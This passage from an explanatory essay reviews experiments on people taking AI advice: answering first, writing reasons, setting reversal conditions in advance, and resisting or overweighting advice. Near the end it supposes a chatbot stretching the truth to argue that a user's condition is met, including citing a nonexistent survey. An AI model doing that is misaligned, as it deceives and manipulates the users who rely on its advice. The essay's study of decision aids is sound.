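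Whether answering first helps depends on the AI's accuracy on questions like the one at hand, which may be well below its average. The bakery owner is more likely to gain from answering first about the lease than about standard tax rules, because the chatbot has no information about her baker but probably has everything relevant on the tax rules.

This calculation, like the earlier break-even calculation for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, assumes that people would treat the AI's answers the same way however often it was right. The trainee teachers' AI was right only half the time.

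### The results side by side

Two further experiments may help answer this question, but no results have been reported for either. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people make repeated decisions in a forecasting task inspired by aviation. The experiment varies whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer, and whether they receive warnings about the AI's accuracy.

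The other, trial 19001 in the AEA RCT Registry, involves managers making three business decisions. One group answers each case, sees the AI's advice and may then revise. The other group works without AI on the first two cases and gets advice only on the third, again after answering. The trial tests whether earlier experience with AI advice changes how managers respond to it, but since everyone answers first, it can't compare answering first with seeing the advice first. By 15 August 2026, only 94 of the planned 200 managers had taken part, and the researchers extended recruitment to 1 September.

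In every row of the table except the last, the first figure in each pair is for people who answered first, and the second is for people who saw the AI's answer first or alongside the task. Percentages show the share of correct answers, except for the doctors' results, which are average scores.

| Study | Participants and task | AI wrong | AI right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays | 66% and 62% (clearest findings) | 94% and 96% (clearest findings) | 90% and 91% |
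| Yan | 240 trainee teachers, including a group without AI | 53.5% and 37.3% | 65.2% and 66.2% | 59% and 52%, with half of the advice wrong |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 people judging defendants | 43.2% and 34.2%, with the AI's rating on screen | 35.1% before seeing the AI's ratings, 63.2% after (both cases right) | – |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | 260 people judging defendants | 31.3% and 29.5% (all three cases right) | No reliable difference between judgments before and after seeing the AI's ratings | – |
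| Kokje and colleagues, third experiment | 86 people matching faces, with advice after a first answer only if the AI disagreed | 62% and 72% | 95.7% and 94.0% | 93.2% and 92.3% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors diagnosing written cases | Not separated | Not separated | 82% and 85% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 197 people classifying tissue samples | 63% after practising alone, 63% without practice | Almost no errors in either group | – |

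## What does writing down reasons add?

Most experiments on answering first asked people for a choice, a rating or a number, and people can give any of these on a hunch. The bakery owner could write "refuse, 40%" in a few seconds without thinking about her baker. Writing out her reasons takes longer, so it is worth doing only if it helps more than writing down the answer alone.

### What a written reason could do

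Writing down her reasons might make her examine the evidence. To finish the sentence "I would refuse because", she has to look for a problem, and she may then remember that her baker is leaving.

Research from before chatbots suggests that writing can broaden people's thinking. Global Cognition summarises studies that Sieck and Yates published in 1997, in which people who wrote about a decision before making it built a more complete picture of the problem. They were less affected by subtle influences than the control groups were, and more confident that they had chosen well.

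Writing down her reasons could also keep her criteria from shifting. If she has noted that staffing and the second-year rent matter most, she can see that the chatbot's assessment of the shop is based on something else. Without the note, she might come to believe that a busy street was her main test all along. In the Anthropic trial, the agent's influence was strongest on what to measure, which is a choice of criterion.

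A dated note could also help her months later. Koehler and Beauregard's students couldn't reconstruct what they would have guessed without someone else's answer, but she could look up her own guess. The note would be useful for this even if writing it had no effect on her decision. As the estate agents' explanations showed, the reasons she wrote down might not be the ones that led to her decision, but the note would show that she had them before the chatbot could supply any.

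### Justifying a decision after reading the advice

The best evidence that asking for reasons changes how people use AI advice is an experiment with 129 students in an American data science course, reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another interpreted possible results illogically. Students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half of them, chosen at random, also had to write a brief justification for each decision.

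Students who had to justify their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the other students accepted 65%. Those who justified their decisions also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the others, so they seem to have become more discerning rather than more suspicious of all suggestions. The difference for sound suggestions was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval includes a decrease of four or five percentage points in acceptance. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally encounter.

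A further 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted them all, compared with 16% of those who also had to give reasons. The difference between 31% and 16% narrowly missed statistical significance.

The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote something like "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Some repeated the benefits that the AI had promised, such as better flow, without considering whether the change suited their proposal. These students wrote a justification, but the AI supplied its content, so the loss of reasons occurred even with the remedy in place. Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be factually wrong. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or was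 irrelevant to it, and they might have accepted an equally fictitious theory that supported their hypothesis.

It is odd that such thin reasons helped so much. One explanation is that writing them made students spend longer on their decisions. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who had to write justifications spent a median of about 297 seconds deciding, compared with about 121 for the others. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were wrong. Tao and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they note that general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too. They propose a comparison with students who spend the same time writing something that doesn't evaluate the advice.

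Students read each suggestion before giving their reasons, which is the more serious limitation for judging whether writing reasons beforehand helps. The experiment therefore tests whether justifying a decision makes people examine advice more closely. It can't show whether people would have kept to reasons they wrote before seeing the advice. The students could compare the suggestions with their own drafts, but 59 of the 129 said they had used AI while drafting.

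### A rationale for the AI to comment on

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants for investors, both based on GPT-4o. The 21 participants, most of whom had experience of investing in funds, built and revised portfolios on a simulated trading platform, using both assistants in random order. One recommended funds at the press of a button. The other asked participants to write down their reasons for the trades they were planning, then returned the text with its own comments added in bold, on matters such as risk and diversification. It was instructed not to recommend specific funds.

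After receiving comments on their rationale, people mostly made the trades they had planned, and only 23% of their trades were new. With the assistant that recommended trades, 45% of their trades matched its recommendations. The two figures measure different things. Nobody recorded a plan before seeing the recommendations, so some of that 45% may have been trades people would have made anyway.

Before people learned how their portfolios had performed, 86% felt confident in the decisions they had made with the recommendations and 67% in those they had made with the comments. Afterwards, 43% were satisfied with the decisions they had made with the recommendations and 67% with those they had made with the comments. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people who wrote a rationale understood their risks better. Their portfolios also became slightly more diversified across countries, but the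 difference was small compared with the variation between people. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few participants. People who wrote a rationale also received a different kind of advice, so the effect of writing can't be separated from the effect of the advice.

The interviews give a better idea of what writing down reasons might do. Some people said that comments on their own reasoning were easier to check than a recommendation with no clear basis. One admitted following the recommendations "without thinking too much about it".

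Others became attached to what they had written. One participant said that investors with a strong belief treat contrary comments as noise, because "you just want to believe in your belief". Another recalled searching the feedback for sentences that confirmed the strategy. People who were still undecided said they got more from the comments than people who had already worked out a full rationale. Because the assistant had read the rationale, its comments were not an independent second opinion, and several people found them merely reassuring.

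The round with the rationale also took longer, at an average of 17.5 minutes compared with 8.6 for the round with recommendations. People spent about half of the 17.5 minutes writing. Ten people preferred the assistant that asked for a rationale, and eleven preferred the other.

### Settling the criteria first

The evidence that people can protect their criteria by committing to them early comes from studies that didn't involve AI. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to judge applicants for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. An applicant might be streetwise but have little formal education, or the reverse. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths.

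People who shift their hiring criteria can discriminate while believing they are choosing on merit. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria had helped cause it.

Something similar could happen with AI advice. Even if the chatbot's advice about the street, the opening rent and the ovens is accurate, the bakery owner might accept it and, without noticing, start treating those three things as what makes a shop succeed. If she had already ranked staffing first, she would at least have to decide whether to change her ranking.

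The comparison is limited because an AI's answer, unlike an applicant's sex, may provide a good reason to change the criteria. An applicant's sex has no bearing on which skills a police chief needs. But if the chatbot explains that new bakeries more often fail for lack of passing trade than for lack of staff, the bakery owner ought to give the street more weight than she did in her original ranking. The hiring result therefore supports writing criteria down so that changes to them are visible, but not refusing to change them.

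Uhlmann and Cohen's participants adjusted their criteria to suit a candidate they already favoured. Someone who has no preference when she asks a chatbot lacks that motive, but she might still adopt its criteria because she has no others in mind. Committing to her own criteria before asking could help her too, but the hiring experiments didn't test this.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) gives a reason to think the risk is real. As its title indicates, people who see an AI's reasoning can make less use of what only they know. The longer of the two versions of that reasoning gave three reasons for the decision in the first person, as if the AI were still working the problem out. A chatbot's answer about the lease might read similarly, and the baker's plans are the kind of knowledge it could crowd out.

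### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

The main evidence against writing down reasons comes from a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject, so both groups spent time writing. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who wrote about their subject and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

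In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then give those reasons too much weight. For example, a student who can describe a jam as chunky may start to judge it by its chunkiness.

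Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for personal taste, but a later study measured people's satisfaction with their own choices instead. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt that the jam study shows that thinking is harmful. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they point out that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused some of the flavours. In an early version, five people explained their reaction to each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people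 are too few for a firm conclusion. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they gave, which suggests they knew what they were basing them on.

A direct replication of the jam study is hard to find, but the psychologist Nalini Ambady got a similar result when people made a judgment after watching a short video clip. Those who had to give reasons did much worse than those who answered at once, after a delay or after a distraction. However, the broader claim that people make complex choices better when they don't think about them has not held up well. In an experiment with almost 400 people, described in The MIT Press Reader, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, answered immediately or did something else first.

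Explaining a claim can also make people keep believing it after learning that the evidence for it was false. In 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case studies of firefighters. The cases suggested to one group that people who take risks make better firefighters, and to another that they make worse ones. Some participants explained in writing why this would be so. Participants continued to believe in the relationship even after the researchers revealed that they had invented the cases, and the results suggested that explaining it had helped the belief survive.

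The bakery owner might write that she can't run a second shop without an experienced baker, then hire one and still feel that the shop is a bad idea. But Anderson and colleagues' participants were explaining a claim that someone else had given them, so their experiment more closely matches someone who reads an AI's answer and then justifies it in writing. A student in the classroom experiment who accepted the fictitious theory and wrote that it strengthened the proposal might find the theory harder to give up after learning that it was made up, though Tao and colleagues didn't test for this.

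The jam and poster studies apply best to decisions that depend on taste or on a feeling that is hard to explain. The state of a lease, a rent increase and a baker's departure are easy to put into words. But if the bakery owner also has a bad feeling about the landlord, she might leave it off her list because she can't defend it, and then ignore it because it isn't on the list. She could avoid this by deciding first and explaining afterwards, and by including "uneasy about the landlord, not sure why" among her reasons. The investors in Reicherts and colleagues' study also had trouble putting their reasons into words, and one said they "had a hard time describing" why they did things.

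### Comparing an answer with an answer and reasons

None of these experiments tests what giving reasons adds to recording an answer before seeing an AI's advice. A test would randomly assign people to record either an answer alone or an answer with reasons, then show both groups the same advice. No published experiment appears to have done this. Yan's trainee teachers chose a rationale along with each plan, and the doctors in the diagnosis trial listed evidence for and against each possibility, but neither experiment had a group that gave only an answer.

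*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) comes closest to testing this. Its 153 participants predicted whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. One group of 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. Another 48 first estimated how much each fact about the applicant, such as grades, raised or lowered the chance of admission, and the software added up these figures to make a prediction. They then saw the AI's figures for the same facts and discussed the disagreements with it. The remaining 54 worked alone.

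When the AI was wrong, people who had weighed each fact got 47% of their final predictions wrong, compared with 65% for people who had given only an overall prediction. When the AI was right, the two groups went against it about equally often (32% and 29%). The median weight on advice was 0.085 in the group that weighed each fact and 0.538 in the other. The AI was right only half the time, so ignoring it did little to lower people's accuracy.

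The discussion could explain all of this. People who weighed each fact spent a median of 236 seconds on a decision, compared with 33 seconds for the other group, and 21 of the 48 said talking to the AI had helped them find problems with its views. The AI also moved its figures towards the participant's, which left the participant with less disagreement to resolve. The size of the move depended on how strong it rated the participant's argument and how uncertain it was. For example, if it was completely certain and rated an argument at 0.5 out of 1, it moved a third of the way.

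Even so, breaking a prediction into parts made the AI's biases easy to see. The AI had learned from biased data to raise an applicant's chances for being American and lower them for being Asian, and 15 of the 48 participants noticed biases in its opinions. Someone who had already given nationality no weight would see the disagreement as soon as the AI's figures appeared. The study can't show how many people noticed that way rather than during the discussion.

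A cleaner experiment would need three groups, all answering before they see the same advice. The first would give only an answer, the second would add reasons, and the third would add a neutral description of the case, spending as long on it as the second group spends on reasons. If people who wrote reasons rejected more of the wrong advice than people who wrote descriptions, but no more of the right advice, the improvement would have to come from the reasons rather than the extra time. Hiding the reasons from half of the people who wrote them when the advice arrives would show whether the benefit comes from having thought about the reasons or from being able to reread them.

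The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that people who record only an answer make the right final decision 53.5% of the time after wrong advice, as Yan's teachers did after answering first, and that adding reasons raises this by five percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,540 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With six decisions per person, that is at least 257 people per group (Yan had 80), and probably more because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

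Measuring whether people keep their own reasons is even harder, because asking the answer-only group for its reasons beforehand would make it the same as the group that writes reasons. Researchers could instead give everyone the same recommendation but randomly vary the arguments for it. For example, some people considering a lease would read about the street and others about the ovens. A month later, the researchers would ask everyone to explain their decision. If the explanations of people who had written reasons depended less on which arguments they had read than other people's explanations did, writing would have helped them keep their own reasons. Some dependence would be reasonable, since people should learn from good arguments, so the researchers would also need to ask participants which of the arguments had come from the AI.

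## Do reversal conditions written in advance help?

If the bakery owner's note contains only her decision and her reasons, she can see that the chatbot disagrees with her, but not whether it has given her enough reason to change her mind. A reversal condition sets that standard before she reads the reply. It should lead her to accept good advice and reject advice that is merely fluent or confident.

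### What makes a condition usable

A usable reversal condition names something the person can observe and that could turn out either way. "I would sign if the lease let me leave after twelve months without a penalty" is usable because they can read the lease and may find no such clause. "I would sign if I am convinced" isn't, because any reply that persuades them meets it, whether through evidence or style. No reply could meet "I would sign if success were certain", so a person who held to it would reject good advice along with bad.

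Suppose that a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, and that the AI is right in a share *a* of such disagreements. Right advice meets the person's condition with probability *h*, and wrong advice meets it with probability *f*. If the person switches only when the advice meets the condition, the chance of a right decision is

$$a\,h + (1-a)(1-f)$$

In the earlier example, where the person was right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, the AI was right in about 71% of disagreements, and so was anyone who always switched to its answer. With some invented values for *h* and *f*, which nobody has measured, the results are:

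| Condition | *h* | *f* | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific but too narrow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Specific and well chosen | 0.8 | 0.1 | 83% |
| "If I am convinced" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 65% |

The narrow condition blocks nine in ten wrong recommendations, but it also blocks four in ten right ones, so it does slightly worse than always switching. Someone who knows how often they and the AI have been right could instead use the disagreement formula as their condition, switching whenever it gives the AI's answer a higher chance of being right than their own.

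### Two replies about the same lease

The bakery owner's note still says to refuse the lease, at 40%, because of her baker's departure and the second-year rent. She makes her two conditions more precise:

- I will sign if a baker with at least three years' experience has signed a contract to start before the opening. That would raise my estimate to 60%.
- I will sign if the lease lets me leave after twelve months without a penalty. My estimate would stay at 40%, but I could afford to be wrong.

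Suppose the chatbot recommends signing and points to a clause she had missed on page 14 of the lease, which lets the tenant leave after twelve months with three months' notice and no penalty. She finds the clause, checks that no other clause charges her for leaving, and signs. She adds to her note that she signed because of the exit clause. She still worries about the baker, and she will know before the rent goes up that she has to decide whether to leave.

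Now suppose the chatbot recommends signing because the town has plenty of skilled bakers, landlords are usually flexible, and owners who wait for perfect conditions lose the best sites. This meets neither of her conditions, since no baker has signed a contract and her landlord hasn't agreed to an exit clause. She keeps her decision, but the reply is still useful because it prompts her to advertise for a baker and ask the landlord for the clause. If either attempt succeeds, she signs.

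A reply might also contain a good argument that neither condition covers. She could then write down what would have to be true for the argument to hold, and check that before deciding.

### Arguing against an answer

No published experiment appears to have tested reversal conditions with AI advice. Even recent experiments tend to record only a first answer. For example, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person first stated a preference, but did not state what would change it.

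The closest psychological evidence comes from asking people to consider that the opposite of what they think might be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in *Considering the opposite*, which reported two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One examined people's tendency to rate new evidence on a social issue as stronger when it supports their own view. Having some participants ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side reduced this bias more than telling people to be fair did. The question resembles a reversal condition because both involve applying the same standard to evidence whichever side it favours, but participants asked it while reading the evidence rather than setting a standard beforehand.

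*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested a similar method on anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what it was worth. Before half of them gave an estimate, he told them a friend thought the price was too low (or too high) and asked for arguments against the price.

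People who went straight to an estimate gave an average of 2,520 marks after the low price and 3,563 after the high one. Those who first argued against the price gave averages of 2,783 and 3,130. Arguing against the price therefore shrank the gap by two-thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347, although each average came from only 15 people.

A second experiment suggests why this wouldn't help people tell good advice from bad. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election, after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Before estimating, some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. The arguments did not reliably change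 the gap between estimates made after seeing 20% and those made after seeing 80%. Listing arguments against something seems to make it look less likely even when the first figure was already low, so someone who did this with every AI answer would probably reject more of the good ones too.

The car experts found it harder to argue against the more reasonable price. They gave an average of 1.3 arguments against the low price, which was closer to their own estimates, and 2.7 against the high one. If people also find fewer objections to good advice than to bad, arguing against good advice will do less harm to their judgment.

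Reversal conditions differ from both experiments because the bakery owner has to think of what would undermine her own decision before she sees any advice. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less confident in an answer after listing arguments against it. Lower confidence could be useful when an AI is usually right. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people lost accuracy mainly because they overrated their own information. Writing reversal conditions might therefore make people more open to good advice, though nobody has tested this.

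### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "if this situation arises, I will do that", such as "if it is seven o'clock, I will take my pill". In 2006, he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that these plans made people more successful at reaching their goals, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. The usual explanation is that the plan helps people notice the situation and respond without deciding again.

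A reversal condition has the same if-then form, so it might help the bakery owner notice the exit clause and act on it. But if-then plans help people do what they have already decided to do, and don't help them tell whether they have chosen the right condition. She might act just as promptly on a bad one. A safer plan might be "if the chatbot disagrees with me, I will reread my conditions before I reply", which doesn't commit her to either answer.

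### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect

Forensic scientists use a procedure based on a similar idea. A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged, and an examiner who has seen the suspect's print may start to find the same features in the smudge. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a print from the Madrid train bombings. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) describes how the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the print so that they better fitted Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this error was partly why the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a fixed order of work.

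Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a version called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene alone and records its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in each judgment.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's sample.
4. The examiner can revise the first analysis, but has to document every change and stay within set limits.

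A laboratory might limit changes by capping their number, or by letting examiners add features but not delete them. It might also require a second examiner, who doesn't know the first one's conclusion, to review any change to a judgment made with high confidence. An earlier version of the method allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues considered this too weak, because documenting a biased change makes the bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

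That earlier version, *Sequential Unmasking*, was designed for DNA analysis and includes something very close to a reversal condition. Before seeing any suspect's profile, the analyst lists which alleles (variants at particular places in the DNA) would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor to the sample. If the sample is expected to contain the victim's DNA too, the analyst looks at the victim's profile next and updates the list. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last and checks it against the list, which that profile could not have influenced.

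### What researchers have measured

Ulery and colleagues gave 170 fingerprint examiners 22 pairs of prints each. Their software withheld the known print until the examiner had marked the features of the crime scene print, then recorded every later change. Examiners added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they concluded that both prints came from the same person. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since examiners spent more time on prints that seemed to match. But in the one false match, the examiner made extreme changes, adding almost all of the matching features after seeing the known print. A log of changes could flag such a decision for review, but one case isn't enough to tell how reliably.

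In the same study, a strict rule that held examiners to their first assessment would have prevented some correct matches. Examiners judged some crime-scene prints to be good enough only for ruling people out, but when they then saw another print from the same finger, they correctly matched the two 26% of the time. In earlier research that didn't require examiners to mark features, the figure was only 1.8%, so marking features may have changed how they worked.

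Every examiner followed the same order, so the study can't show whether the order prevents mistakes. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) compared different orders in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience assessing offenders. Participants scored a fictitious sex offender on a standard risk scale, which put his risk of reoffending below average. They then said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. Some also read details the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, either before or after scoring him.

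Among people who never saw these details, 48% departed from the scale's score, almost always upwards. Of those who saw the details before scoring, 76% departed from it, as did 72% of those who saw them afterwards. The data favoured no benefit from scoring first over a benefit by about 7.5 to 1. Having the score first did little to protect people from the influence of the details, much as judging first did little for the people who rated defendants in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues.

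Critics objected that the method calls for withholding irrelevant details, and that participants learned the correct score, which wouldn't happen in practice. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that real risk assessors have little guidance on which details to use, so they probably often use irrelevant ones. They agree that other parts of the method, such as documenting changes, still need testing. Their participants never wrote down what would justify departing from the score, so the experiment is evidence against relying on order alone but provides little evidence on whether writing reversal conditions in advance helps.

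### Keeping to a condition when the reply arrives

People may be poor at predicting what would change their minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years, along with the odds they placed on different outcomes. He could then calculate from the odds how much each expert should revise a belief when events went against their forecast. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts who drew on many different ideas made about 59% of the required revision, while those committed to one big idea made 19%. In some exercises, the second group revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

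The bakery owner wrote that hiring an experienced baker would raise her estimate from 40% to 60%. If she moved 59% of the way, she would reach about 52%, and if she moved 19% of the way, about 44%. At 44% she might well refuse the lease even though she had met her own condition. Tetlock's experts had also put their odds on record, so writing a number down evidently doesn't make people act on it. A condition tied to an action ("I will sign") may work better than one tied to a belief, but his results don't show whether it does.

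She could also reinterpret the condition. According to CXO Advisory, when their forecasts failed, Tetlock's experts said, among other things, that they were wrong only about the timing, had come close, or had been unlucky. If the bakery owner finds a baker with two and a half years' experience, she could call that close enough if she now wants the shop, or insist on three years if she doesn't. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which Tetlock told experts about supposed new evidence and randomly varied which side it supported. They examined it sceptically only when it contradicted their views.

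A precise condition leaves less room for this. *What's the Difference?* lists both ambiguous evidence and firm commitment to an initial belief among the things that strengthen confirmation bias. Writing "I will refuse unless" could therefore make the evidence less ambiguous but also commit her more firmly to refusing. She can limit that risk by treating her decision as provisional and committing only to her conditions.

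An AI can also argue that a condition has been met. The chatbot might call the landlord's friendly email "effectively a break clause", or cite a nonexistent survey of local bakers. Checking each claim may not be enough. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research finding that people can doubt an AI's individual claims and still be moved by its overall argument. She could correctly conclude that neither condition has been met and still sign because the shop now sounds like a good idea.

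Reversal conditions that depend on something outside the conversation, such as a signature or the wording of a lease, are harder to argue away. Keeping them out of the chat until the first reply arrives also helps, because the chatbot can't tailor its argument to them. Sharing them after that could be useful, since the chatbot might find a lease's exit clause faster than the user would. The user could also get an independent review, as in forensic science, by giving a business partner the conditions and the lease, but not the chatbot's reply, and asking whether any of the conditions has been met.

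## Does a recorded answer make people ignore good advice?

The bakery owner's reversal conditions are meant to let good advice change her mind. But she has written "refuse" directly above them, which may make her resist any argument for signing, even a sound one. The main objection to recording an answer first is that whatever helps people resist an AI's bad advice may also make them resist its good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people's habit of discounting advice ordinarily protects independent judgment, but a written answer could make that habit too strong.

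### Holding out against a wrong majority

The classic evidence that writing an answer down helps people resist influence comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They asked 101 students in New York which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, but in 24 of the 36 rounds three other people first gave the same wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with these people, who worked for the researchers. Others sat behind partitions and saw the answers as lights on a panel, which the researchers controlled.

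Some students wrote down their own answers before they learned the others'. One group used a toy writing pad and wiped it clean after every round. Another wrote on unsigned sheets of paper and later threw them away, and a third signed their sheets and handed them in. The table shows the average number of times students went along with the wrong majority.

| | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
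| Wrote nothing | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Erasable pad | – | 3.9 |
| Unsigned paper | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Signed paper | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Behind the partitions, writing on paper cut errors by about three-quarters, and writing on the pad cut them by a third. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote on paper felt that others could see their answers, even when they hadn't signed them. Students with the pad were accountable only to themselves. The pad still kept them from misremembering their first judgments, which is also one purpose of a prior record. If the same pattern holds with an AI, the bakery owner should stick more closely to her first answer when her partner will read her note than when she deletes it.

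The experiment can't show whether the students became more discerning or just more stubborn. Their own answers were nearly always right, and the researchers counted errors only when the majority was wrong, so sticking to a first answer could only help. Much of the majority's influence also came from the students' wish to fit in, and people have less reason to feel that with a chatbot. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished this wish from treating other people's answers as information, and wrote that information from "a measuring or computing machine" could influence people in essentially the same way as information from other people.

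### Why people favour their own answer

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not for an adviser's, and they discount views they can't justify. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, favour this explanation. The bakery owner remembers her baker announcing the move, but she knows nothing about the shops the chatbot's 60% is based on.

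Writing down an initial estimate can also make people neglect information they receive later, apparently because they have an internal desire to act consistently. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that asking people to do this made their final beliefs substantially less accurate.

Even a trivial choice can reduce the influence of the evidence that follows it. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people saw eight numbers, then eight more, and estimated the average of all sixteen. Halfway through, they had to either choose whether the average so far was above or below 50, or press the space bar. The later numbers influenced their estimates less when they had made a choice. A similar task with moving dots gave the same result.

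A first choice also affects what people look for. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants gathered more information about the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, and so tended to keep it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled which evidence they saw. In a chat, the user controls most of the evidence they see, so the bakery owner who has written "refuse" might ask five questions about staffing and none about the street.

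Overconfidence is another possible cause. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance made too little use of an accurate AI, much as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did. In *They don't know better than I do*, participants could rely on their own judgment of some moving dots or on a crowd's. The crowd's was always the better choice, but many chose their own, and those who did were more confident without performing better.

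First estimates influence people similarly when the adviser is an AI. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, had people in South Korea rate companies' credit, then showed them ratings from an AI that was more accurate than they were. People were more likely to adjust their ratings when the AI's were far from their own, but their first estimates still strongly influenced their final ratings. They relied less on those estimates when they could also see the company's credit score from the previous year.

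Whether writing down an answer makes people more likely to ignore good advice depends on which of these explanations is right. If people favour their own answer because they know the reasons for it, or because they overrate themselves, then having an answer is enough to cause the problem, and leaving it unwritten won't help. If they want to be consistent, writing the answer down makes them more stubborn. Writing down the reasons might do the same, since explaining a claim can make people keep believing it after the evidence for it has been discredited.

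### Seeing the advice before forming a view

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested what happens when people can't form a view of their own. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. About half gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final one. The rest saw only a letter in place of each food's name, and had to work out an answer from six estimates by people who had known the name.

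The students who knew the food were off by an average of 91 calories at first and 76 after seeing the advice. Those who didn't know the food were off by only 66. Averaging all six estimates, the student's own and the five advisers', would have given an error of about 55. The students who had given their own estimate first left it unchanged 52.5% of the time, so five advisers helped them only about as much as averaging their estimate with one other could have.

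In the second study, with 89 students, nobody recorded a first estimate. Those who knew the food saw its name together with six estimates, so they got the advice first. Their average error was again 76, compared with 66 for those who didn't know the food. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an estimate as soon as they know the question, then prefer the advice closest to it. Writing the estimate down doesn't seem to have made people's use of advice any worse. But this compares groups from two separate studies, whereas Falk and Zimmermann tested the effect of writing a first estimate directly and found that it did harm.

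A third study, with 92 people, suggests that people can use their own knowledge if they bring it in late. Half of the participants gave an answer based only on the advice, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They changed about 80% of their answers, and their final answers had an average error of 66, compared with 78 for people who had known the food from the start. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60% but did not make them more accurate.

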